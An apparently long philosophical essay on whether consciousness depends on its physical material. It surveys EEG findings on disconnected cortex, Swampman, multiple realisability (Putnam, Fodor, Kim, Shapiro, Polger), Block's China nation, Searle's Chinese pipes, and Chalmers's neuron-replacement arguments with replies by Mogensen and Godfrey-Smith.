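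Colombo and colleagues therefore used EEG recordings. From the records of a hospital in Milan, they selected ten children who were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side of the brain in the other three. The children were awake for both recordings, which took place on average about six months before surgery and 20 months after it. A neurologist removed all the parts of the recordings that contained epileptic activity.

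The team measured the strength of slow waves (fewer than two cycles per second) and how steeply EEG strength falls as frequency rises. The fall is usually steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Its steepness is useful here because it can reveal consciousness in people dreaming under ketamine and in locked-in patients, not just whether someone is in touch with the world. For comparison, the team used recordings of 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime nap.

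| Measurement in the awake patients | Before surgery | After surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow waves stronger on the diseased side than on the other | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Steeper fall on the diseased side than on the other | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| State that the diseased side most resembled | Very light sleep | Deep sleep |
| State that the other side most resembled | Wakefulness | Wakefulness |

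The pattern was still present nearly three years after surgery in the patient recorded longest after the operation. It resembled ordinary sleep, but the slow waves were weaker and longer than in sleeping children, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none.

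Colombo and colleagues are rightly cautious about this. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious with very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes may also miss small areas with more wakeful activity. The diseased side was somewhat slow even before surgery, there were only ten patients, and nobody recorded them asleep. The researchers suggest sending magnetic pulses into the isolated cortex to see how complex its response is, and testing whether it can tell familiar smells from unfamiliar ones when the connection for smell is intact.

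Besides blocking signals from the senses, the surgery cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep it awake, so these patients are not like televisions that have lost only their aerials. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections with the other side, but it kept those deeper connections and didn't slow down significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. A dreaming brain has lost most of its contact with the surroundings but still has these deeper connections.

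If that is right, the isolated cortex is quiet mainly because it lacks the signals that would wake it, rather than because it lacks sensory input. This gives some support to Thompson and Cosmelli's emphasis on the deep structures that regulate the body. The finding suggests that consciousness may need more than cortex, but since those structures are part of the brain, it doesn't suggest that consciousness needs anything outside the brain.

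### A duplicate without a past

Even if a brain can do without signals for a night, its past signals may determine what its thoughts are about. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning destroys his body. By chance, it also turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, without anyone noticing a difference.

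Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he didn't learn the word from dealing with houses. Davidson doubts that Swampman means anything by the sounds he makes or has any thoughts.

Television pictures give a simpler example. Suppose random interference on an untuned set happened to look exactly like news footage of the prime minister giving a speech. It wouldn't be a picture of the prime minister, because she had nothing to do with producing it.

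Hilary Putnam had already argued that meaning depends on surroundings as well as on what is in the head. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are in all relevant respects like ours. He later applied similar reasoning to a brain that has always been in a vat, arguing that it can't think about trees as we do because it has had no contact with real ones.

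These arguments are about what thoughts refer to, so they don't show that Swampman feels nothing when he stubs his toe. Block makes this distinction using the example of a brain that forms by chance. He thinks it would have the same kind of experience as a normal brain but would not represent the same things. Swampman could have a vivid experience of seeming to remember a wedding, although he has no wedding to remember.

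Some philosophers connect the two questions more closely. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske argued that experiences are representations and that what they represent depends on the functions evolution gave the senses. Swampman's senses have no evolutionary history, so Dretske accepted that he would have no experiences. This is hard to believe, because Swampman's nerves are doing exactly what Davidson's would have done. It also conflicts with the common physicalist view that experience depends only on the present state of the body and brain.

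Functionalists can disagree with Davidson about thought as well. Swampman has a state that makes him go to the kitchen when he is thirsty and answer "in the fridge" when someone asks where the milk is. If a belief is whatever state plays that role now, he has a belief about the milk. If the role includes having learned about milk by encountering it, he doesn't have the belief yet, but he could presumably acquire it after encountering milk a few times.

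The rebuilt brain is in a much better position than Swampman. What its owner once saw and heard shaped the strengths of its synapses, and the scientists deliberately restored those strengths. When she says "Paris", the word still has a causal connection with the city, through her old memories and the scientists' records. If a storm had scattered her cells and then, by coincidence, blown them back into the same arrangement, that connection would be much less clear. By Davidson's reasoning, she might then have to learn about Paris again before she could think about it, even though everything would seem the same to her.

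## Multiple realisability and its critics

Rebuilding a brain from its own neurons can't establish whether silicon chips organised in the same way would also be conscious, whether scientists or a storm put the cells back. An experimenter would have to vary the material to find out whether it matters.

Taking a 1950s television apart and successfully rebuilding it a hundred times from its own valves likewise wouldn't show whether a television could work without valves. (A valve is a glass tube in which a voltage controls a stream of electrons crossing a vacuum.) Engineers settled the question by building one with transistors. Nobody has built a brain from another material that everyone would accept as conscious, so the case for substrate independence rests on arguments. The best known starts from the claim that nature has already produced the same mental states in very different brains.

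### What different televisions have in common

In valve sets and early transistor sets, a beam of electrons sweeps line by line across the back of the screen, whose coating glows where the beam strikes it. In a liquid-crystal set, a lamp shines behind the whole screen, and the crystals at each point let through more or less of its light.

| Description | Valve set | Early transistor set | Liquid-crystal set |
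| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it does | Shows the match | Shows the match | Shows the match |
| How it forms the picture | Sweeping beam | Sweeping beam | Lamp behind crystals |
| What controls the current | Valves | Transistors | Transistors |

Whether the three sets do the same thing depends on which row is used to compare them. In the first row, all three are realisers of one kind of device. The second row groups the transistor set with the valve set, and the third groups it with the liquid-crystal set. None of these groupings is wrong, although a viewer will care about the first row and a repairer about the other two.

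Block makes a similar point about computers in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). A computer multiplies by combining simpler operations, such as adding 1 to a stored number. Its program explains how it multiplies, but only a wiring diagram explains how it adds 1. The program is the same whether the wiring uses valves, transistors or relays.

Functionalists expect consciousness to be like showing a match on television or running a program, which different kinds of hardware can do. Their opponents suspect it may be more like the sweeping electron beam in a cathode-ray set, which a liquid-crystal set lacks however good its picture is.

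### Putnam on pain and Fodor on money

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argues against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. He says that for the theory to be true, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus would all have to be in that same state when in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Any extraterrestrial that felt pain would have to be in it too.

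Putnam granted that a mental state might be the same physical state in octopuses and mammals, since the two had separately evolved very similar eyes. But the brain-state theory was supposed to cover every mental state, so one exception would refute it. If a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal are in different physical states, hunger isn't a brain state. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there was at least one such case. A defender of the theory could define hunger as one state in mammals or another in octopuses, but Putnam dismissed such lists as ad hoc.

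He himself proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A table would specify, for each state and each sensory input, how likely the organism is to go into each other state and to produce each movement. His main evidence was that people recognise mental states in animals by their behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for something to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is a reason to expect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry.

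The argument that hunger is a functional state is weaker than the argument that it isn't identical to any one physical state. If hunger really has several physical realisers, it can't be identical to any one of them. It doesn't follow that hunger is a functional state, only that functionalism is consistent with multiple realisability and the identity theory is not. Putnam pointed out that even a body with an immaterial soul could fit his machine table.

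Jerry Fodor extended the argument from psychology to most of science. According to Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, the simplest way for one science to reduce to another is the way cooking reduces to chemistry. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' rule.

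Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that economics can't reduce to physics in this way. His example was Gresham's law, often summed up as "bad money drives out good". People have paid one another with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics would mention that list. Fodor expected the same of psychology, particularly if machines without neurons could share a person's psychology.

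He was still a physicalist. He believed that each individual pain is a physical event, but denied that pain as a type matches any type in neuroscience or physics. This view became very popular because it let philosophers reject souls without expecting neuroscience to replace psychology.

### Kim's comparison with jade

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the conflict between multiple realisability and the brain-state theory was only apparent. "There is only one winning lottery number" seems inconsistent with "it is 03" and "it is 61", until someone adds that 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain could be one brain state in humans and another in octopuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives temperature as a scientific parallel. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a vacuum, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature.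 Physicists don't conclude from this that temperature is something over and above the physical.

Jaegwon Kim accepted such "local" reductions and drew a more damaging conclusion from them. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them happen to be jadeite, the results provide no evidence about nephrite, so they don't support any general law about jade. Likewise, if pain is physically quite different in humans and octopuses, experiments on human pain provide no evidence about octopus pain.

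Kim also argued that a particular pain can cause only what its realiser can cause, and that scientists classify things by what they can cause. On this view, pains with different realisers belong to different scientific kinds. According to McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed*, Kim concluded that multiple realisability would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". There could be separate sciences of human pain and octopus pain, but no science of pain in general.

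McClamrock rejects this conclusion, as do many others. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that many different kinds of objects have a mass of one gram, yet discoveries about some of them carry over to the rest. The philosopher Gene Witmer gave the example of a good night's sleep. Its physical details differ from one night to the next, but people can still learn from experience what it does for them.

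These replies show that variety among the realisers isn't enough to make pain like jade. They leave open whether pain is like mass, which depends on how much of what researchers learn about pain in one species is also true in others. Researchers can investigate this. Because of Kim's argument, functionalists still need to find truths about pain in general that go beyond their definition of it.

### When two realisers really differ

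Other critics doubt that mental states have such different realisers. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused defenders of multiple realisability of a double standard. In their view, the defenders describe mental states coarsely, so that anything an octopus does when it needs food counts as hunger, but describe brains finely, so that small anatomical differences count as different brain states. If both are described coarsely enough, the brain states may match as well as the hungers do, and if both are described finely enough, no two people have the same brain state or exactly the same hunger.

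Neuroscientists rely on such matches. Much of what they know about human vision comes from studying macaques, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated means. This is good evidence about monkeys and people, who inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, but it is weaker evidence about octopuses and no evidence about silicon systems.

Whether memory has one realiser or several also depends on the level of description. Humans use the hippocampus for memory and bees use the mushroom bodies, so memory has different realisers if one compares brain structures. But the philosopher John Bickle pointed out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones, so memory may have a single realiser if one compares molecules.

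Lawrence Shapiro argued that two realisers differ only if they do the job by different means. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design aren't different realisers, because only the metal's rigidity matters for removing corks and both metals are rigid enough. Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two devices share the properties that let them do the job, they are not different realisers, but if they don't, hardly anything interesting will be true of both. A camera-like eye and an insect's compound eye both enable an animal to see, for example, but he calls shared laws of this sort "numbingly dull".

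The first half of the dilemma suggests that replacing neurons with silicon chips might not show that consciousness is multiply realised. If the chips worked only by copying every property that matters, consciousness might have one realiser in two materials, like the corkscrews. Shapiro would then deny that it was multiply realised, although it would still occur in silicon. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to know whether a machine could feel pain. The philosopher Carl Gillett also challenged Shapiro's assumption that realisers have to be properties of the whole object. If properties of the parts can be realisers too, the differences between the atoms in steel and aluminium may count after all.

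The second half seems too strong. A valve set and a liquid-crystal set form pictures by different means, but movement looks jerky on both if they show too few pictures a second. This is true of both because both have to suit human eyes, not because it is part of the definition of a television.

Mark Couch returned to the eyes that Putnam had mentioned. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. As a result, they respond to different light and at different speeds, so they don't have quite the same function. Couch argues that scientists who find a physical difference often go on to find a functional one. If the same is true of hunger, Putnam's octopus and mammal may have similar states rather than the same one.

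### Mousetraps and computers

A spring trap and a glue trap catch mice by different means, so mousetraps are multiply realisable even by Shapiro's standard. But all mousetraps need mice, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses this to distinguish multiple realisability from medium independence, which also requires that the inputs and outputs can be physically different. Computation qualifies, he thinks, because a computer can work on voltages, the positions of cogs or the pressure of water, as long as differences within the medium follow the right rule.

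A television falls between a mousetrap and a computer. Its signal can arrive as radio waves, as electricity in a cable or as light in a fibre, and its circuits process the signal much as a computer would. But its output has to be visible light because people need to see it. If consciousness is like a mousetrap, other materials might produce it, but only if they acted on the right things, such as hormones, blood pressure and damaged tissue. That restriction would not apply if consciousness is like computation.

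In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro suggest that so many philosophers still find the thesis obvious after fifty years of objections because of this link with computation. The argument is that thinking is computing and any material can compute, so any material can think. Polger and Shapiro question both premises.

Scientists can describe a process computationally even if the process isn't a computation. Digestion turns undigested food into digested food, as a function turns inputs into outputs, but nobody infers that stomachs are computers. Computational models of the brain may likewise be useful descriptions without showing that the brain is a computer.

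Polger and Shapiro also find an ambiguity in the claim that computation is "abstract". A mathematician's computing machine is an abstract object, like a number, and can have an infinitely long memory tape, which no physical machine has. A description of a real computer is abstract only in that it leaves out details, and this doesn't give the thing described more realisers. For example, describing water as "the stuff that fills the oceans" doesn't mention hydrogen, but water is still H2O.

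This creates a problem for Piccinini. If he defines medium independence by saying that the inputs and outputs are multiply realisable, he can't use it to prove that computation is multiply realisable. If he says instead that a computation is sensitive to only some physical properties, such as the rate at which neurons fire, the same is true of almost any causal process. The way a ball rolls down a slope, for example, doesn't depend on the ball's colour. Polger and Shapiro conclude only that describing thinking as computation doesn't prove that things other than brains could do it. They don't claim that brains are uniquely suited to thinking.

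They make a similar complaint about Fodor's money. Gold coins wear down, and dishonest people shave metal from them. People then spend the light coins and keep the heavy ones, which is how bad money drives out good. So Gresham's law applies because the physical details of money sometimes matter, although Fodor used it to show that they don't. The example still partly supports him, since the same thing could happen with silver coins, but it doesn't support the idea that anything at all could serve as money.

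### Five kinds of functionalism

If two systems can be alike under one description and different under another, a functionalist has to say which description matters for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five answers, each requiring a closer match than the one before.

| Level | What a duplicate must share with a person | What may still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural | The same responses to the same inputs | Everything inside |
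| Computational | The same steps in processing information | The hardware that carries out the steps |
| Causal structure | The same pattern of physical parts affecting one another | Whether the system keeps itself alive |
| Organismic | The same regulation and upkeep of a body | How it interacts with its surroundings |
| Organism and environment | The same interplay of senses, movement and surroundings | Any physical detail that leaves this unchanged |

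They define the critical level as the coarsest description that still includes everything consciousness depends on. If the critical level is computational, a program that reproduces a brain's processing is conscious on any computer that can run it. If it is organismic, the same program on a desktop computer is not conscious, but an artificial creature that maintained its own body might be.

A theory can also accept one of these levels but allow only certain realisers. Block has more recently discussed a "meat hypothesis", on which consciousness depends partly on the biological mechanisms that carry out the functions. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field also restrict the realisers, because they require the parts to affect one another through such a field.

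Chandaria and colleagues say that a coarser description always has many possible realisers, because it groups together systems that differ in detail. They add that this doesn't show that consciousness has realisers in different materials. Choosing a level of description also doesn't settle how close the match has to be. Two people who agree that consciousness requires a system for broadcasting information might still disagree about whether the system must have a limited capacity, as it does in humans.

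### A nation and some water pipes

Block's most famous example is a system that meets a functionalist's requirements but doesn't seem to feel anything. He first imagines a robot with a human-looking body and a crowd of tiny men in its head. A card on the wall shows the robot's current state, and lights show its inputs. Each man follows one rule. For example, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the rules make up the kind of table Putnam had in mind, and it describes a particular person.

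Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, at the time about a billion people. Each has a radio link to the others and to an artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. For an hour, the nation responds to every input as the person would. According to Putnam's kind of functionalism, it therefore has the person's mental states, including any pain. Block thinks there is serious doubt whether the nation feels anything.

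In popular versions of the story, each citizen does the job of a neuron, but in Block's, each one follows a rule. A billion rules would be too few even for a machine with thirty on-off switches if every combination of settings counted as a separate state, because there are more than a billion combinations. A version with one person per neuron would need 86 billion people. Block can accept that a real nation would be too small, because his argument requires only that such a system be possible in principle.

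The nation would also be slow. If it took a second for each step that a brain completes in a millisecond, an hour's work would produce less than four seconds of thought. It wouldn't count as a duplicate by the standard Mogensen describes, which requires a duplicate to enter the same states at the same times. But if the nation lacks a mind, its speed is probably not the reason. Block imagines intelligent beings who seem almost motionless until someone watches them in time-lapse film, and who have to slow down films of humans to make sense of them. Their slowness is no reason to deny that they have minds.

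Putnam had tried to rule out such cases in advance. He added that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that could feel pain themselves, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single creature in pain. Block answers with a story about people smaller than electrons, who fly spaceships in formations that behave exactly like ordinary atoms. A traveller settles among them and eats food grown from this matter until her body consists mostly of spaceships. Her neurons work as they always did, and Block sees no reason to think she would stop feeling pain. If he is right, conscious parts don't prevent the whole from being conscious.

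John Searle used water pipes in 1980 to make a related point about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese follows instructions in English for opening and closing valves in a huge system of pipes. Each junction corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. A question in Chinese determines which valves he turns first, and the right answer in Chinese comes out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the pipes copy the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

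One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and imagine all the pipes, and still not understand Chinese. The example also differs from a brain, where activity at one synapse helps cause activity at the next. Here, every effect passes through one man reading instructions. A functionalist who thinks causal structure matters could say that the pipes have the wrong structure, and that valves that opened one another would be a fairer test.

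Searle also argued that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that this depends on what is being simulated. A simulated tikka masala can't feed anyone, but digital money is still real money. Searle's comparison assumes, without showing it, that minds are more like food than money in this respect.

### Whether to trust the intuition

Many functionalists accept that the nation would be conscious and say that this only seems absurd. Someone inside the nation would see people pressing buttons, just as a visitor to Leibniz's mill would see parts pushing one another, but a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't see experience either. The blog post *Thinking About Materialism* explains why even a brain seems unlikely to have experiences. People imagine a mental state by imagining being in it, but imagine a physical system by imagining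 looking at it, so the two would seem different even if they were the same thing.

Block agrees that grey tissue is no more plausible as a source of experience than a crowd of little men. But he points out that we know brains can be conscious because we have brains and are conscious, and we have no such knowledge of nations. The nation's behaviour doesn't show that it is conscious, because its designers built it to imitate a person, and that design would explain why its artificial body winces whether or not it feels pain.

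This seems right but limited. If intuitions about strange systems are unreliable, the nation example is a poor refutation of functionalism, but that unreliability is not evidence that the nation feels anything.

Excluding the nation is also harder than it seems. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it credits too many things with minds and "chauvinist" if it credits too few. A functionalist could require the same inner psychology as humans, but that would exclude Martians who enjoyed our films and wrote good philosophy while processing information quite differently. Loosening the definition of inputs and outputs would make the theory too liberal. A very rich person might then arrange Bolivia's finances so that credits and debits matched the states of his own mind, and the theory would imply that the Bolivian economy had the same mental states as he did, including headaches.

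### Thoughts without feelings

Block allows that the nation could have some kinds of mental state. If remembering is storing information and using it later, for example, a system with the right organisation would remember. He mainly doubts that the nation would have experiences.

He supports the distinction with a thought experiment about identical twins. At birth, a surgeon gives one of them lenses that swap red and green. Both grow up calling grass "green" and fire engines "red", and by the age of 21 they function in the same way, yet grass may look to one as fire engines look to the other. There seems to be no comparable case for beliefs. If one twin believed that a shop was open and the other believed that it was shut, they would act differently. So beliefs appear to depend on functional organisation in a way that the look of a colour may not.

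A functionalist could reply that the nation would believe it had a headache whenever the person did, and ask how anyone could be wrong about that. Block thinks people can be wrong about it, and that if they can't, the nation doesn't have the belief either, so functionalism fails for beliefs as well. Daniel Dennett holds that there is nothing more to experience than the judgements people make about it. If he is right, anything that duplicates the judgements duplicates the experience, but Block thinks this view denies experience rather than explaining it.

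Block suggests that pain, the usual example of multiple realisability, is a feeling that plays a certain role. After a frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, patients often say that they still have pain but that it no longer bothers them. If Block is right, the role could have many realisers even if the feeling had only one.

Putnam's evidence concerns the role a mental state plays. An octopus that hunts for crabs, eats them and stops when it is full has a state that does what hunger does in a person, but its behaviour doesn't show how that state feels, or whether it feels like anything. Polger has argued that an octopus's experiences probably differ from a human's to the extent that their brains differ. If he is right, an octopus and a human could both be hungry without having the same experience.

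## Replacing neurons one by one, and what the material may contribute

An octopus differs from a person in both material and organisation, so comparing the two can't show which of these affects how hunger feels. A better experiment would change the material and keep everything else the same. Suppose the scientists who took the brain apart rebuild it with an artificial part in place of each neuron, and each part affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did.

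An engineer could replace the valves in a 1950s television one at a time with small transistor circuits that have the same electrical behaviour. If the set still showed a picture, it evidently didn't need valves. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons in the same way, she would talk and behave normally, but that wouldn't show whether she still had experiences. Philosophers have therefore tried to settle the question by argument.

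### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described this kind of replacement in 1980, in a short reply to John Searle. Searle had argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding, because a system also needs the right causal powers. In Pylyshyn's example, which concerns meaning rather than experience, integrated circuits replace more and more of a person's brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn said Searle's view implied that the person would probably keep speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it, and he found this an astonishing thing to believe.

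The philosopher Tom Cuda discussed neuron replacement in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985). "Chauvinism" is Block's word for theories that credit too few things with minds. Chalmers turned neuron replacement into two arguments about experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

Chalmers imagines watching a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow uniforms, fans shouting around him and perhaps a throbbing headache. He then imagines a silicon chip replacing one of his neurons. Tiny devices convert the chemical and electrical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert its output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can join them. The replacement continues until no neurons remain. If the brain's supporting cells also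 affect how it works, chips replace those too.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the all-silicon brain has the same organisation as the original but no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. A long series of brains connects the two, each with slightly more silicon than the one before, and all with the same organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
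4. It is implausible that such a small replacement could remove a whole rich experience.
5. If experience fades instead, someone in the middle of the series has only faint experiences but is convinced that they are vivid, although he is perfectly rational.
6. That is implausible too.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon brain has experiences.

Chalmers defends the fourth step by arguing that if replacing one neuron could end someone's experience, a surgeon could turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. The surgeon could narrow the change down to a few molecules. Any cut-off, whether at 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would seem arbitrary. In every fundamental law that physicists know, a small change in one quantity produces a correspondingly gradual change in another.

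The fifth and sixth steps concern a man Chalmers calls Joe, whose brain is about half silicon. Joe sees a washed-out pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and has only a twinge of headache. Yet he raves about the colours and may complain about the noise, because his brain is organised like the original and so produces the same words and judgements. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but so do their abilities, and they don't insist that they are wide awake. Joe, however, can still tell apart shades of red that, by hypothesis, look identical to him.

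Searle had imagined a more frightening outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, a patient finds that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. This patient is right about his experience but can't report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could constitute the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably wouldn't attribute the horror to the chips.

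Real people can be badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the way these patients form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether someone with a silicon brain would have the same experiences as before. She might see blue where she used to see red, and people in the middle of the series might see shades in between. None of them would be badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was, so Chalmers needs another argument to rule this out.

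He divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue look so different that one could not change into the other in ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one stage must make a difference large enough to notice, even though it replaces only a tenth of the brain. A surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that stage, installs it in the patient's head beside the neurons it copies, and adds a switch that puts one or the other in control.

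The patient looks at an apple while the surgeon flips the switch back and forth. If the material affects how colours look, the apple looks red to her, then bluer, then red again. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she doesn't react or think that anything odd has happened. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that her experience could change so much without her noticing while she was paying full attention.

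He keeps the replaced portion small because swapping half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. He acknowledges that the argument can't exclude differences too slight to notice, or differences that arise only because one system runs faster than another or has a different history. He thinks it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed these exceptions and no others.

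Chalmers adds that if the fine physical details of neurons affected experience, everyone's experience of colour might keep shifting, since molecules in the brain constantly move and change. Someone who thinks consciousness requires neurons needn't accept this, because a neuron with a few different molecules is still a neuron, while a chip isn't.

Chalmers says that if anyone performed the experiment, the subject would report a constant red and the evidence would be hard to dispute. But people who think the colour would change also predict this report, because her organisation hasn't changed. The report therefore can't do much to decide between the two views. Their prediction that the colour would change while she reported a constant red is strange, and that counts against them even without the experiment. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the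 two.

Chalmers accepts that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible. He concludes from both arguments only that, under the actual laws of nature, anything with the right organisation has the corresponding experience. Even a dualist can accept this. The conclusion also applies to Block's nation, since the arguments work equally well if surgeons replace the neurons with people instead of chips.

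### Whether the argument begs the question

Block thinks it does. He says the dispute is about whether experience would change, even if replacing neurons with chips made no difference to behaviour. He also questions the claim that Joe's mind is working properly, because the processes by which Joe examines his own experience give him completely wrong results, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as the original's because they have the same organisation. But he is assuming that organisation is all that matters for working properly, which critics deny.

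Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap here, but wouldn't be surprised if someone managed to fill it, because something strange is clearly going on with Joe. That seems fair, but all the evidence that rational people are generally right about their own experience comes from people whose brains consist entirely of living tissue. Extending the claim to someone whose brain is half silicon is reasonable if the material doesn't matter, and much less reasonable if it does.

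Another doubt comes from a theory about ordinary brains. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. Other regions may have no access to this activity, so a healthy person could have an experience they cannot report. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's. If they are right, people's judgements about their experience can fail to match it even in ordinary brains, and Joe is less peculiar than he seems.

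### When it is unclear whether something is a brain

Mogensen tries to resist the argument without claiming that Joe is wrong about his experience. Suppose someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, it is unclear whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze statue of anyone else there. Mogensen thinks that, in the same way, it could be unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, even though he definitely has no other, such as one of washed-out pink.

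On this view, consciousness is a particular kind of brain activity, and "brain activity" has no sharp boundary. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes less and less true to call it brain activity. No single chip changes the claim that the brain has the experience from true to false. At no stage does someone definitely have a faint experience but think it is vivid.

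Many philosophers, including Chalmers, share Segal's doubt that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen answers that people evolved from single-celled organisms by very small steps, and that a sharp boundary somewhere along the way would be hard to believe. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. Insisting that consciousness has a sharp boundary therefore comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

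The order of replacement creates a harder problem. If surgeons start with all the neurons that carry visual information, one might expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing. He would then be a conscious, rational man who fails to notice that he is blind. Mogensen avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism, that the parts of a conscious brain's activity produce experience only because they belong to a larger pattern that is conscious as a whole. Joe's hearing then can't continue independently of that pattern. If it is unclear whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity, it is unclear whether he has any experience at all.

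This doesn't imply that ordinary blindness would remove all experience, because the overall pattern in someone with a damaged visual cortex lacks visual information but still consists entirely of brain activity. Joe's chips still supply the visual information, so he has the original pattern in a mixture of materials.

Holism is controversial, and in an earlier draft Mogensen called the need for it the greatest weakness of his response. But it helps explain why a person's sights, sounds and feelings seem to belong to one experience, and Chalmers accepts a version of it. Those who reject it often do so because they favour theories like Lamme's, which undermine the fading argument in another way. In his account of partial brains, Mallah takes the opposite view to holism, that experience could disappear piece by piece and leave the person convinced that nothing was missing. A critic of Chalmers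 needs only one of these accounts to be right about Joe, and at most one of them can be.

### Whether experience could stop suddenly

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, one particular chip ends Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright socks until it is no longer legible. Perhaps whatever carries an experience can likewise deteriorate while the experience continues to present a bright world, until nothing is left to carry it.

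The comparison shows how a small change could end something vivid. But faint handwriting is harder to read, whereas the chips pass on signals as well as the neurons did. The chips fall short only in not being neurons, so replacing neurons with them counts as deterioration only if neurons matter in the first place.

Two other philosophers, Sebastián and Martínez, offered a mathematical defence of sudden loss in 2024. They suppose that *H*, the vividness of experience, changes at the rate

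*dH/dt* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons and can be negative. *H* settles where the right-hand side is zero. When *L* is 0, the stable level of *H* is 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, the only level left is zero, so losing one more neuron makes experience collapse.

Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it does, *H* passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. The patient would therefore call her experience vivid while it faded, though perhaps only for a short period.

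### How exact a replacement could be

All these replies grant that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks this doesn't really make sense, and credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with persuading him. In his view, two systems can be more or less similar in function, depending on how finely one compares them, but physically different systems can't be functionally identical in every respect.

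Timing is the simplest example. If a chip responds a millisecond later than the neuron did, or two processes that used to coincide now happen at slightly different times, the brain is doing something different, even if the difference seems unimportant. Godfrey-Smith expects small differences to accumulate as more chips go in, both in the brain and in behaviour. The organisation then changes, so there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

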